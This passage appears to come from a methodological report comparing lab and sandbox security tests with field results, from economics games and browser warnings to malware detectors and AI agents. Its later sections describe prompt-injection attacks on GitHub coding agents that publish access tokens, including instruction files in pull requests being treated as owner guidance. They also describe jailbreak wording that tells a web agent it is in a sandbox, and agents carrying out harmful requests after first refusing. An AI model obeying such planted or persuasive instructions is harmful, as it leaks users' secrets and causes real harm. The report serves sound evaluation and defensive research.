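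*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), the published version, adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The average correlation between behaviour in the games and in the field was 0.14, and about 40% of the correlations were statistically significant. At 0.14, a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in what people do in the field. There may well be a relationship, but it is too weak to identify which people are generous.

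Researchers also disagree about what the games should predict. Earlier studies had compared them with behaviour as varied as catching shrimp and registering library books. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, explain that this disagreement lets a game's defenders say it was never meant to predict a behaviour when it fails to, and find an analogy afterwards when it succeeds. They reviewed papers in leading journals and surveyed experimental economists to find out which field settings the experts expected each game to match. Security testers can avoid the problem by naming the target setting before they run the test.

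An individual agent should be easier to study than an individual person. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's participants played each game once, and a single decision is weak evidence of someone's character. A tester can run the same agent thousands of times and measure its tendencies in the sandbox precisely, but the agent may still behave differently elsewhere.

### Peer effects at work

The most favourable evidence for the predictive value of laboratory experiments comes from a 2015 review by the economists Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas. It covered 34 studies of how a worker's output responds to a colleague's output. Eleven took place in laboratories, and the other 23 used data from real workplaces, with workers including fruit pickers, supermarket cashiers and doctors.

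Across the laboratory and field studies combined, when a colleague's output rose by 10%, a worker's own output rose by about 1.2% on average. The laboratory and field averages differed by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.55). Results varied about as much among laboratory studies as among field studies. Herbst and Mas concluded that laboratory studies get the size of the effect right as well as its direction (quantitative external validity).

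The evidence that laboratory and field effects match in size is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A P value of 0.55 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the data are compatible with laboratory effects anywhere from somewhat smaller than field effects to more than twice as large.

The average also poorly predicts the effect in any single workplace. The standard deviation of the true effect across studies was 0.16, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, colleagues' hard work would reduce a worker's output in nearly a quarter of settings.

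Laboratory and field results agreed less well in one case. Mas and Enrico Moretti had found in 2009 that supermarket cashiers worked harder when productive colleagues could see them, apparently because of social pressure. Van Veldhuizen, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans tried to reproduce this in a laboratory, where they could rule out other ways for workers to influence each other. Their participants knew how productive the others were and could adjust their own effort, but the effect did not appear. The laboratory version may have lacked something that matters in a shop, such as working beside the same people every week.

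The news report *Study shows economic studies done in lab offer similar results* (2015) summarises an explanation for the overall agreement from the economists Gary Charness and Ernst Fehr. They suggest that researchers who simulate workplaces know the standard objections to laboratories and design their experiments to address them. These researchers can add incentives, recruit people who are not students, or compare their participants with workers whose employers also watch them. If so, the agreement is stronger evidence for carefully designed laboratory experiments than for laboratory experiments in general.

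### Gaps that come from publication

A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, meant to influence people without banning anything or changing their financial incentives much. Governments have set up "nudge units" to use nudges on a large scale. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published nudge trials with all 126 eligible trials from two of the largest units in the United States. The units' trials covered 23 million people.

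The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, by 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials. These two averages alone are not enough to show that nudges lose most of their effect outside academic research.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper, the typical published nudge had 484 people in the group that received it, and the typical government nudge had about 10,000. The typical published trial could therefore reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, compared with 0.8 points for the typical government trial.

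Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points. In a typical academic trial, the estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If researchers write up only significant results, every published estimate from these trials will be at least three times the true effect. In a typical government trial, an estimate of about 0.6 points is enough, so the trial will usually detect the effect and estimate its size fairly accurately.

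The published results look as if they went through such a filter. For every paper whose strongest result narrowly missed statistical significance, there were more than four whose strongest result narrowly reached it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in journals from over 8 points to 3.2, with a wide margin of error.

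Differences between the trials, such as academics' more frequent use of contact in person and the government units' reliance on letters and emails, explain most of the gap that remains after the correction. Journals may also select nudges that really are better, as well as those that did well by chance. The working paper had concluded that publication bias could account for the entire gap, so the 70% estimate depends on the statistical model.

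This comparison sets academic trials against government ones, rather than strictly laboratory against field, but the lesson applies to both. A published result may shrink in a new setting because the original number was too high, not because the setting changed.

Published attack success rates could be inflated in the same way. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of an attack, each of which works half the time, and tries every version on 84 cases, the number in WASP. The measured rates will vary by luck, and the highest will average about 58%. If the researcher reports only that version, its rate will probably fall by about 8 points when someone else tests it, even in the same sandbox. Likewise, a developer who tries ten defences and reports only the best will overstate its protection.

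Larger samples reduce the bias that comes from selecting significant results for publication. Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers, and significant results were overrepresented among them too, but the samples were so large that this introduced much less bias.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Among people who worked on nudges in practice, the median forecast was 1.95 points.

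### Failing to replicate and failing to generalise

Researchers replicate a study by repeating it as closely as they can with similar people. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably a fluke or an exaggeration, and there may have been nothing to carry over to the field. A result fails to generalise when the effect is real and reappears whenever someone repeats the original experiment, but is weaker or absent elsewhere. A single comparison between laboratory and field cannot distinguish a failure to replicate from a failure to generalise.

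Some of the reversals that Mitchell found in social psychology may reflect weak original findings, since many psychology results fail to replicate. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on repeats of 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were on average half as large. In social psychology, about 25% of the repeats had significant results. Laboratory economics did better in a 2016 project led by Colin Camerer, in which 11 of 18 experiments replicated, with effects about two thirds of their original size.

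Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018, measured how much results vary from place to place by repeating 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings replicated. The other 13 effects were mostly weak or absent everywhere, so local conditions probably did not cause the failures. Variation between sites was mostly small and was concentrated among the larger effects. Results also differed very little between people who took part in a laboratory and people who took part online.

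These projects kept the procedure the same at every site. In 2024, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues compared how much results vary across populations with how much they vary across experimental designs that test the same hypothesis. Results varied relatively little across populations but a lot across designs. For security tests, this suggests that agreement between two teams who run the same sandbox is weak evidence about the live web. Agreement between two sandboxes that different people built in different ways would be stronger evidence.

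Results vary more between places when the outcome depends on institutions and customs. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) used census data to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times, in countries around the world and years going back to 1960. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is largely a matter of luck, researchers can use this to study how family size affects mothers' work. Dehejia and colleagues tried to predict the effect in one country and year from the results in others.

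Some of the variation was predictable. Facts about the country, such as how many people had jobs, reduced prediction errors more than facts about individual mothers, such as their age. The same individual fact also had different implications in different countries, so a 35-year-old woman in a poor country might respond differently from one in a rich country. Dehejia and colleagues caution that they had few facts about individuals and that some country-level facts were closely related to the outcomes.

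Reweighting a sandbox result by page length corrects only for a feature of individual pages. Features of the whole setting, such as the harness, may matter more and may also change how page length affects the agent. Testers need results from several settings to estimate these effects.

Dehejia and colleagues also asked where a researcher who can run only one experiment should run it. Their method picks the place whose result would predict the results elsewhere with the smallest average error. A security team that can run only one live test could choose its platform in the same way.

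The economist Eva Vivalt pooled evaluations of aid and development programmes, which differ in what they do as well as where they do it. Dehejia and colleagues report that she found programmes run by governments tended to do worse than those run by non-governmental organisations. It was still hard to predict where a programme would work, and knowing who ran it, the region, the type of programme and the type of outcome improved the predictions only modestly.

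### Features that went with close agreement

Large laboratory effects were the most likely to hold in the field. In Mitchell's data, about one in forty of them reversed direction there, compared with almost one in four small effects. A sandbox result is likewise safer to rely on when one agent or defence beats another by a wide margin.

Agreement was also better when the measurement closely resembled the behaviour it was meant to predict. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested survey questions about generosity, trust and fairness on students in Tehran. Students' answers about what they would do in a described game predicted how they played the real game, but their answers to general questions about their character mostly did not. Both the survey and the games took place in an experiment, so this result doesn't show how well the answers predict behaviour in ordinary life, but it favours tests that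 copy the decision of interest over tests of a general trait such as "robustness".

Vanhove and Harms also found that agreement between laboratory and field results depended on the type of study. Effect sizes were closest when researchers measured things without manipulating them, when they predicted outcomes from people's moods or personalities, and when the outcome was an attitude. Rank orders agreed best when the outcome was an attitude or a decision. Security tests look less promising by this standard, because the tester plants an attack and the outcome that matters most is what the agent does. The agent's stated views on suspicious instructions may therefore be a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

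Mitchell suggests that work psychologists' laboratory results may predict field results well because these researchers distrust laboratories. Researchers who expect colleagues to ask whether a result will hold in a real company have a reason to address this in advance, much as Charness and Fehr described. He also considers the simpler explanation that applied researchers study effects that others have already shown to be robust.

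A subfield's good record still does not guarantee that its next laboratory result will hold in the field. In Mitchell's data, work psychology usually had a higher correlation between laboratory and field results than social psychology, but leadership studies reversed this pattern. For leadership, the correlation was 0.93 in meta-analyses by social psychologists and 0.63 in those by work psychologists, although these figures rest on only seven and ten comparisons, respectively.

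## How security tests of people and of malware compared with field data

Security researchers have compared tests with field data both for people who meet a security warning and for programs that might be malware (malicious software). The tests of people tended to make security look worse than it was, because participants ignored warnings that many people heed when their own accounts are at risk. Malware tests made it look much better, since detectors that caught over 90% of malware in a sandbox caught about 17% of it on users' machines.

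### Bank customers with real and invented accounts

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to look up information on its website. Of these, 28 logged in to their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with an invented account and password, and 20 of them also read that the doctor wanted to protect the password. Each participant worked alone in a Harvard classroom on the same kind of laptop.

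Software on the laptop made the connection to the bank look less safe with each login, although it was secure throughout. The software first removed the padlock and the "https" that mark a secure connection. Next, a maintenance notice replaced the picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real site. Finally, the software showed a full-page warning that recommended closing the site.

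All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could confirm typed their password when the padlock was missing. When the picture disappeared, all 35 role players and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts carried on. The groups differed much only at the warning page, where 63% of role players and 36% of people using their own accounts went on to enter their password.

People using an invented password lose nothing if someone steals it, which probably explains the difference. But this can affect behaviour only when people notice the danger. Almost nobody reacted to the missing padlock or picture, so the results for role players and real customers were nearly the same for those two clues.

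The evidence for a gap between role players and own-account users is fairly weak. Across all three clues, own-account users behaved more securely (P = 0.037), but the difference was not significant in the cleanest comparison, which leaves out role players who had read about the doctor's concern for security (P = 0.18). In that comparison, 36% of own-account users and 56% of role players entered their passwords at the warning page. Schechter and colleagues also dropped three own-account users who said they had entered their passwords when the software had recorded that they hadn't. Including them would put the own-account rate between 32% and 44%, depending on what they actually did.

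Even the people using their own accounts were in a laboratory. They may have felt safe at a university, and the researchers had promised in the consent form not to record private information. Some may have felt obliged to finish the tasks in return for their $25. Patrick argued in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the psychology of taking part in research made the study overestimate how often the bank's security features fail in real life.

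Schechter and colleagues acknowledge these biases but list others that work in the opposite direction. People may take more care when they know they are being watched, and a customer with a bill due has more reason to ignore a warning than a participant with a made-up task. The study also lost some of the customers most likely to be careful, because three people refused to sign the consent form over concerns about their banking data.

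### Browser warnings in the laboratory and at home

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013. Many were certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The paper compared its results with two laboratory studies of these warnings. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues gave 100 people simple tasks, such as looking something up on their bank's website. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study in 2011 with a more representative group.

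| Setting | Browser | Continued past the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2009 | Firefox 3 | 55–60% |
| Laboratory, 2009 | Internet Explorer 7 | 90–100% |
| Laboratory, 2011 | Firefox 3.5 | 80% |
| Laboratory, 2011 | Internet Explorer 7 | 72% |
| Field, 2013 | Firefox | 33% |
| Field, 2013 | Chrome | 70% |

Firefox users were much more cautious at home than in either laboratory. In the 2011 study, 46% of participants said they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Akhawe and Felt therefore attribute part of the gap to the setting, but not all of it, because Mozilla had since reworded the warning. Their Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people who used pre-release versions of the browser.

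Laboratory tests don't always overstate how careless people are. Chrome users continued past certificate warnings more often in the field than Firefox users did in the 2009 laboratory study, and about as often as Internet Explorer users did in the 2011 study. Akhawe and Felt suggest that repeated exposure may be part of the reason. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Chrome users continued past the most common type of certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and did so faster. A laboratory participant who sees only one warning doesn't have time to form a habit of dismissing them.

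Whether a browser remembers users' decisions also affects the measured rate at which they continue past warnings. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox remembers the decision to continue, so the user sees two warnings and continues past one, a rate of 50%. Chrome warns on every visit, so the same user sees ten warnings and continues past nine, a rate of 90%. Field data can therefore mislead as easily as a sandbox score if two products count attempts differently.

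The two laboratory studies ranked the browser warnings differently. Firefox's warning worked much better than Internet Explorer's in 2009 and slightly worse in 2011. Participants in the second study could use the browser they preferred, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. A buyer comparing two web agents faces a similar problem if each developer chose its own test tasks.

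Field rates also vary over time. The weekly share of Chrome users who continued past the same malware warning ranged from 11% to 25%. Akhawe and Felt think the rate depended on which sites were on Google's list of dangerous pages at the time. For example, if a well-known site accidentally loads an advert from a listed address, Chrome warns the site's visitors, who may trust the site and ignore the warning.

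Field experiments can predict the effect of a change more closely. Google later tested a redesigned certificate warning on people's own browsers, and the share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, an increase of 25 points. This is a favourable case for prediction because the test and the release involved the same product and similar users.

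In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. This let them study outside a laboratory why people click, which click counts don't show.

### Simulated phishing

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other private information. Researchers can study phishing in the field by sending harmless imitations to people who don't know about the experiment. Schechter and colleagues describe one such study that Jagatic and colleagues ran on a university campus. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of students responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. In another field study, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, an average of 11% of an auction site's members logged in to answer a fake message.

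In a laboratory study by Wu and colleagues, participants played the assistant of a fictional John Smith and had to protect his passwords. Fake websites fooled them 34% of the time. That is roughly twice the field result for an unknown sender and half the result for a friend, so whether the study overstated or understated the danger depends on which attack it is meant to represent.

Sandboxed tests of web agents have the same difficulty, because an attacker who knows the user can write a much more convincing message than one who doesn't. A test that plants the same generic comment on every page would not measure this difference. Realism also had a drawback in the campus study, which took place without the students' prior consent. Many of them felt angry and violated when they found out.

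### Malware in a sandbox and on users' machines

Security companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox and record a trace of what they do, such as which files they create and which other programs they start. A machine-learning detector can learn from many traces to tell malware from harmless software. On a user's machine there is no time to run each new program in a sandbox first, so the detector has to judge the trace the program leaves there.

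A program's trace from a sandbox may look very different from its trace on a user's computer. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same malware can behave differently from one run to the next because of its surroundings, the passage of time or deliberate evasion. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same records to measure how much this variation affects detectors. The study had about a million traces from one antivirus company's customers in over 100 countries, covering some 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones. It compared them with traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes.

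Kaya and colleagues trained three kinds of detector and set each to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs. The table shows the share of malware that the best kind caught.

| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 93.2% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 63.5% |
| First sandbox | Users' machines | 16.7% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49.5% |

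These figures are for the versions of the detector that did best on users' machines, which a developer with only sandbox data could not have identified. The versions that did best in the first sandbox caught 95.0% of malware there but only 11.2% on users' machines, so choosing the detector with the top sandbox score made real-world detection worse.

The detector did much worse in the second sandbox than in the first. This was a useful warning, but it still greatly understated the problem. Traces from users' machines usually differed from both sandboxes more than the sandboxes differed from each other.

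The detection rate fell partly because the malware that reaches the detector on a user's machine is harder to detect. Simpler tools such as blocklists have already removed the obvious malware, so the detector receives only what they missed. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the families (groups of related programs) found on users' machines, the detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%.

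Reweighting by malware family, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula, therefore accounts for about 40% of the fall to 16.7%. The rest remains because, even within a family, the detector caught programs less often on users' machines. Much of this remaining gap came from differences in how programs behaved.

Some of those differences were artefacts of the sandbox. In the first sandbox, 9% of the programs left a trace containing a file name apparently connected with the Sogou web browser, and all of them were malware. On users' machines, the file name appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such artefacts, which seem to come from the software installed on each sandbox. A detector that relied on them would do well only in the sandbox that produced its training data.

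Malware authors caused other differences deliberately, often by programming their software to stop when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. The detectors learned to treat short traces as suspicious. This improved their scores in the sandbox, but on users' machines short traces were no more likely to come from malware than longer ones. *PFUZZER*, by Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, describes malware that reacts to its environment as probably the longest-standing challenge for automatic analysis.

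The absence of a user changed how even harmless programs behaved. On users' machines, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloaded updates or appeared to start a game, depending on what the user clicked. In one sandbox it only downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. The Opera browser's updater, which needs no clicks, behaved almost identically everywhere.

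Kaya and colleagues then tried to improve the detectors by matching the training data to the malware families on users' machines and by training the detectors to respond similarly to two sandbox traces of the same program. Together, these changes raised the detection rate from 17% to 22%. Training on traces from users' machines helped far more, but the detectors still missed about half the malware. The sandbox was therefore not the only problem, as the cases that reach a detector in use are also hard to classify.

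The gap may be larger or smaller today, since the records date from 2018. They also cover only Windows machines. Kaya and colleagues could not see how the commercial sandboxes were set up, and a sandbox that better imitated an ordinary computer might have produced a better detector.

### Why lab-only evaluation is a pitfall

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) identifies ten common mistakes that can make a security system look better than it is. They include lab-only evaluation, sampling bias and spurious correlations (clues that predict the right answer only in the researcher's own data). *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reproduces the list.

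The malware results show why testing only in a laboratory should be a separate item on the list. The easy cases and the Sogou file name both raised the detector's score. Nothing in the sandbox results would have alerted a researcher to this, and a larger test in the same sandbox would have measured the inflated score more precisely. Kaya and colleagues mention a similar problem with systems that detect unusual network traffic, some of which had learned the specific internet addresses used in an experiment. Arp and colleagues urge researchers to test systems "outside the closed world".

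### Causes that also apply to web agents

None of these researchers studied web agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. The problem of missing surroundings applies most directly. Like the Roblox launcher, an agent may never show some behaviour in a sandbox because nobody replies to its message or a linked service doesn't exist. Sandbox tests should predict live results better for an attack that needs only one page of text than for one that depends on what other people or services do next.

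Artefacts are mainly a problem for defences. A filter trained on attacks from one sandbox could learn to rely on that sandbox's invented company names or the stock phrases in its planted text, and miss attacks that lack them. Testing the filter on a sandbox its developers have never used would reveal some of this weakness, though the malware results suggest that its performance could drop further on the live web.

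**Credentials without value** affect agents differently from people, because an agent has nothing of its own to lose in a test or on the live web. Invented credentials can still distort the result if they look fake and the model treats the situation as a test. And if a stolen password opens nothing, the attack ends there, so the test cannot show what the attacker would have done with it.

**Drift over time** also affects tests of agents. Kaya and colleagues could not simply rerun their old malware, because malware often stops working when its authors' servers go offline. A planted link also stops working when its site goes offline, and an agent that ignores it may look safer than it is. Developers also update models and harnesses, and site owners change their pages, so even an accurate live test goes out of date.

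Some causes of the gap between lab and field results depend on human motives. An agent doesn't feel obliged to earn $25 or get tired of seeing the same warning every day. Agents do have a tendency somewhat like people's desire to finish a task, because developers train them to complete what users ask, and this may lead them to proceed despite a warning. But the same trained model runs in the sandbox and on the live web, so this tendency alone would not make its behaviour differ between them.

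## The same attack run in a simulation and on a live system

Running the same attack in a simulation and on a live system, then comparing the outcomes case by case, gives more direct evidence about AI agents than studies of bank customers or malware detectors. Few studies have done this with agents. In the most detailed comparison, which concerns coding agents on GitHub, the best of three simulators came close to the live success rate but missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked live. The comparisons on ordinary websites are smaller, and none tests prompt injection on a live site.

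### Coding agents in real GitHub workflows

GitHub hosts code and can run a series of automatic steps, called a workflow, whenever something happens in a project. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine called a runner. Several AI companies offer workflows in which an agent reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mentioned Anthropic's version. In many public projects anyone can open a pull request, and the agent that reads it has a token that gives access to the project.

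Isbarov and colleagues' tool, GitInject, creates a new project, installs a workflow, submits the attack in a pull request or bug report, and waits for GitHub to run the agent. A program then checks whether the harm happened, for instance whether a secret now appears in a public comment. For attacks that instead try to make the agent overlook a flaw in the code, a language model grades the agent's review, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

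The comparison with simulators combined ten attack tasks with five models from Anthropic and Google and two user requests (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed test). Of the 100 combinations, it included 69 "channels", each with a live outcome and a result from all three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Fourteen of the 69 attacks succeeded live.

### Missing files and missing barriers

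An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the planted instruction and its environment allows the harm to happen. The simulators ran real models, so they could test whether the agent followed the instruction. Their errors were mainly about whether the environment would allow the harm.

One attack tells the agent to read a settings file and publish the contents. On a real runner, an earlier step of the workflow has saved an access token in that file, so an agent that obeys publishes the token. The simulators give the agent a fake command line without that file, so the read command returns nothing. They record a failed attack even though the agent obeyed the attacker.

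The simulators can also make the opposite error, recording successes that could not have happened on GitHub. A real runner can strip a secret from the environment where the agent's commands run, and it can block connections to outside machines. The simulators do neither, so an agent that tries to read the secret or send data out succeeds.

The simulators also failed to reproduce how much authority an instruction carries. The harnesses in these workflows treat files with certain names as guidance from the project's owner, even when those files arrive in a stranger's pull request. Isbarov and colleagues tested the same text on live workflows both in such a file and in the pull request's description. They made 14 of these comparisons, using the seven models against which at least one file-based attack had succeeded. In ten of the comparisons, the attack worked from the file but not from the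 description.

Live runs can mislead too. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and it proposed one against a workflow that repairs failed tests. The attack worked in all five live runs from the project owner's account. When the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow, because it leaves a required field empty for outsiders' pull requests. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a simulator would have reported a serious vulnerability. Their first five runs would have led to the same mistake, even on a real system, because the attacker had the wrong account.

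### A nearly correct total made of wrong cases

| | Live successes caught | Live failures scored as successes | Attack success rate | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 17.4% | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 0% | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 0% | 79.7% |
| Live GitHub | – | – | 20.3% | – |

AgentDojo scored 12 of the 69 attacks as successes, a rate of 17.4%. The live rate was 20.3%, so a tester who saw only the two totals would conclude that the simulation had worked well. The totals are close because the errors nearly cancel:

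AgentDojo rate − live rate = (false successes − missed successes) ÷ channels = (8 − 10) ÷ 69 = −2.9 percentage points

This formula doesn't include the four attacks that AgentDojo caught. AgentDojo's total would have been the same if it had missed all 14 real successes and wrongly flagged 12 other attacks.

The case-by-case correlation between AgentDojo's results and the live ones is only about 0.15. Picking 12 of the 69 channels at random would catch at least four of the real successes about one time in five. A developer who fixed only what AgentDojo flagged would spend time on eight attacks that already fail on GitHub and leave ten that work unfixed.

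The cancellation also depends on the mix of tasks. With the same simulator and agents, but without the eight channels that AgentDojo wrongly flagged, its rate would be 4 in 61 (7%), against a live rate of 14 in 61 (23%).

Agreement is also a poor measure because most attacks fail. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, yet they detected none of the successful attacks. Because 55 of the 69 attacks failed live, a program that always answered "failed" would also score 79.7%, and its score would rise as successful attacks became rarer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 already resisted the file-based attacks that older models from the same companies followed. If that continues, simulators will agree with live results more often even if nobody improves them.

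### How much the GitHub result can support

Isbarov and colleagues stress that the three simulators were not designed to imitate GitHub runners. They limit their criticism to these simulators in this setting, and expect that a simulator with realistic runner files would narrow the gap.

The researchers also chose the tasks. Six of the ten depend on something that exists only on a real runner, and two more run into barriers that the simulators lack. A simulator can represent only the other two faithfully. This selection made large errors almost certain. The comparison is strong evidence that leaving out parts of the real environment can reverse a result, but AgentDojo's 71% miss rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary set of attacks.

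The 69 channels also amount to fewer than 69 independent observations, because they come from only ten tasks. A task that fails in the simulator because a file is missing will fail with every model. Isbarov and colleagues give a 95% interval of 45% to 88% for AgentDojo's miss rate, but the true uncertainty is probably wider. The simulators used AgentDojo's standard attack wording or the nearest equivalent, so in some channels the attack may have differed from the live version in wording as well as environment.

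GitHub workflows also differ from web browsing. The agents mostly run commands and read files, whereas a web agent clicks through pages that other people designed. The same two kinds of error could still occur on websites. A sandboxed shop may have no saved payment card for an attacker to use, and a sandboxed bank may lack the confirmation step that would stop a transfer. But the GitHub data do not measure how common such cases are.

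Even a live result on one platform may not hold on the next. Isbarov and colleagues moved two attacks on Anthropic's coding agent from GitHub to GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Attacks through an instruction file succeeded in all five runs on each platform. But an attempt to steal a token through a pull request description failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, and succeeded every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description as much authority as the instruction file, though they didn't test this. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

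### Harmful requests on mock-up and real websites

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares mock-up websites with the real sites they imitate. In this test, the user is the attacker. The researchers gave a GPT-4o agent ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email in Gmail or applying for a social security number for a person who doesn't exist. They tried each request three times on each set of sites, for 30 runs on the mock-ups and 30 on the real sites.

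People then graded each run. They counted a run as a clear denial if the agent refused and stopped, and as a soft denial if it refused at some point but still took at least one action. Runs without any refusal could end in a workable plan for the harm or in the completed harm.

| Outcome | Mock-up sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear denial | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Soft denial | 0% | 23.3% |
| No denial | 46.7% | 66.7% |
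| Workable harmful plan (part of "no denial") | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Completed harm (part of "harmful plan") | 33.3% | 3.3% |

The agent refused far less often on the real sites than on the mock-ups, but it also did far less harm because it usually failed to carry out its plans. It completed all ten of its harmful plans on the mock-ups but only one of nine on the real sites, where pages contain many more elements and the agent struggled to navigate them.

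The same difficulties may help explain why refusals became rarer. Chiang and colleagues saw the agent refuse a request, then get a login error or fail to find a button, and then try another way to carry out the request. This happened mostly on the real sites, where errors were more common.

Whether a sandbox overstates or understates the danger therefore depends on what the tester counts. The mock-ups made the agent look ten times as dangerous as it was on the real sites when measured by completed harm, but much safer when measured by clear denials. Evtimov and colleagues' two rates for WASP, which count attacks started and attacks completed, could also move in opposite directions between a sandbox and a live site.

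The 3.3% is the figure in the table most likely to be out of date, because it reflects how badly an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, handled complicated pages. An equally willing agent that navigated better would complete more of its plans. Chiang and colleagues could have measured the agent's navigation directly by giving it a harmless version of each task on each site, as Wu and colleagues did in *Harness Matters*.

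Thirty runs per setting is a small sample, and the three attempts at each of the ten requests are not independent. If the agent always responded to a given request in the same way, clear denials would have fallen from about five requests in ten to one in ten. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in seven. The fall in completed harm would be even weaker evidence.

The wording of the requests may also have affected the results. They included a passage meant to persuade the model not to refuse, which told it that it was in a sandbox and that its actions affected nobody. The model had more reason to doubt this on a real site than on a mock-up. Chiang and colleagues had expected agents to be more willing to do harm if they recognised a mock-up. The agent did describe one page in its reasoning as a mock-up of Gmail, but it refused more often on the mock-ups than on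 the real sites. The two kinds of site differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of recognising a test.

### A small check on Amazon and Wikipedia

Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, tested nine models against six kinds of attack on six simulated sites adapted from WebArena and VisualWebArena. In two of the attacks, the malicious instruction comes from the user, either as a jailbreak (a request worded to get around the model's safety training) or as a malicious clause added to an ordinary request, which the paper calls "direct prompt injection". The other four come through the page, as pop-ups, deceptive adverts, distracting elements or planted text.

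The researchers then tested three of the models on the live Amazon and Wikipedia sites. They used only the two user attacks because they had no control over what the live pages contained. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Attack | Model | Six simulated sites | Live Wikipedia | Live Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Jailbreak | GLM-4.5V | 80% | 60% | 40% |
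| Jailbreak | UI-TARS-1.5 | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| Added clause | GPT-5 | 53% | 60% | 40% |
| Added clause | GLM-4.5V | 47% | 40% | 80% |
| Added clause | UI-TARS-1.5 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the live results confirm the external validity of their benchmark. With every row and site weighted equally, the average jailbreak rate was 45% on the simulated sites and 42% on the live ones. But as with AgentDojo on GitHub, the averages are close because larger errors partly cancel. GLM-4.5V's jailbreak rate fell from 80% in simulation to an average of 50% live, while UI-TARS-1.5's rose from 47% to 60%.

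For each attack, the model with the lowest simulated rate also had the lowest live rate, and the other two swapped ranks. Neither result means much with so little data. Ying and colleagues report 20 trials in each live setting, which would normally produce some rates such as 35% or 55%, but every live rate in the paper is a multiple of 20%. Each rate may therefore come from only five distinct cases. If so, a single case would move a rate by 20 points. The simulated rates are also averages over six sites, none of which is a copy of Amazon, so the simulated and live results are not matched pairs.

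We would still learn little about prompt injection from more data of this kind. When the user is the attacker, the malicious instruction reaches the model in the same words on every site, and the page matters mainly because the agent has to operate it. In a prompt injection, the planted instruction has to get onto the page, pass any filter, and influence the model amid everything else on the screen. Simulated and live sites are most likely to differ at these steps, and the live check skipped all of them.

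On the simulated sites, UI-TARS-1.5 almost never followed a malicious clause added to the user's request, though pop-ups worked on it 80% of the time. It resisted every added clause on Amazon, but that is no reason to think it would ignore a pop-up there.

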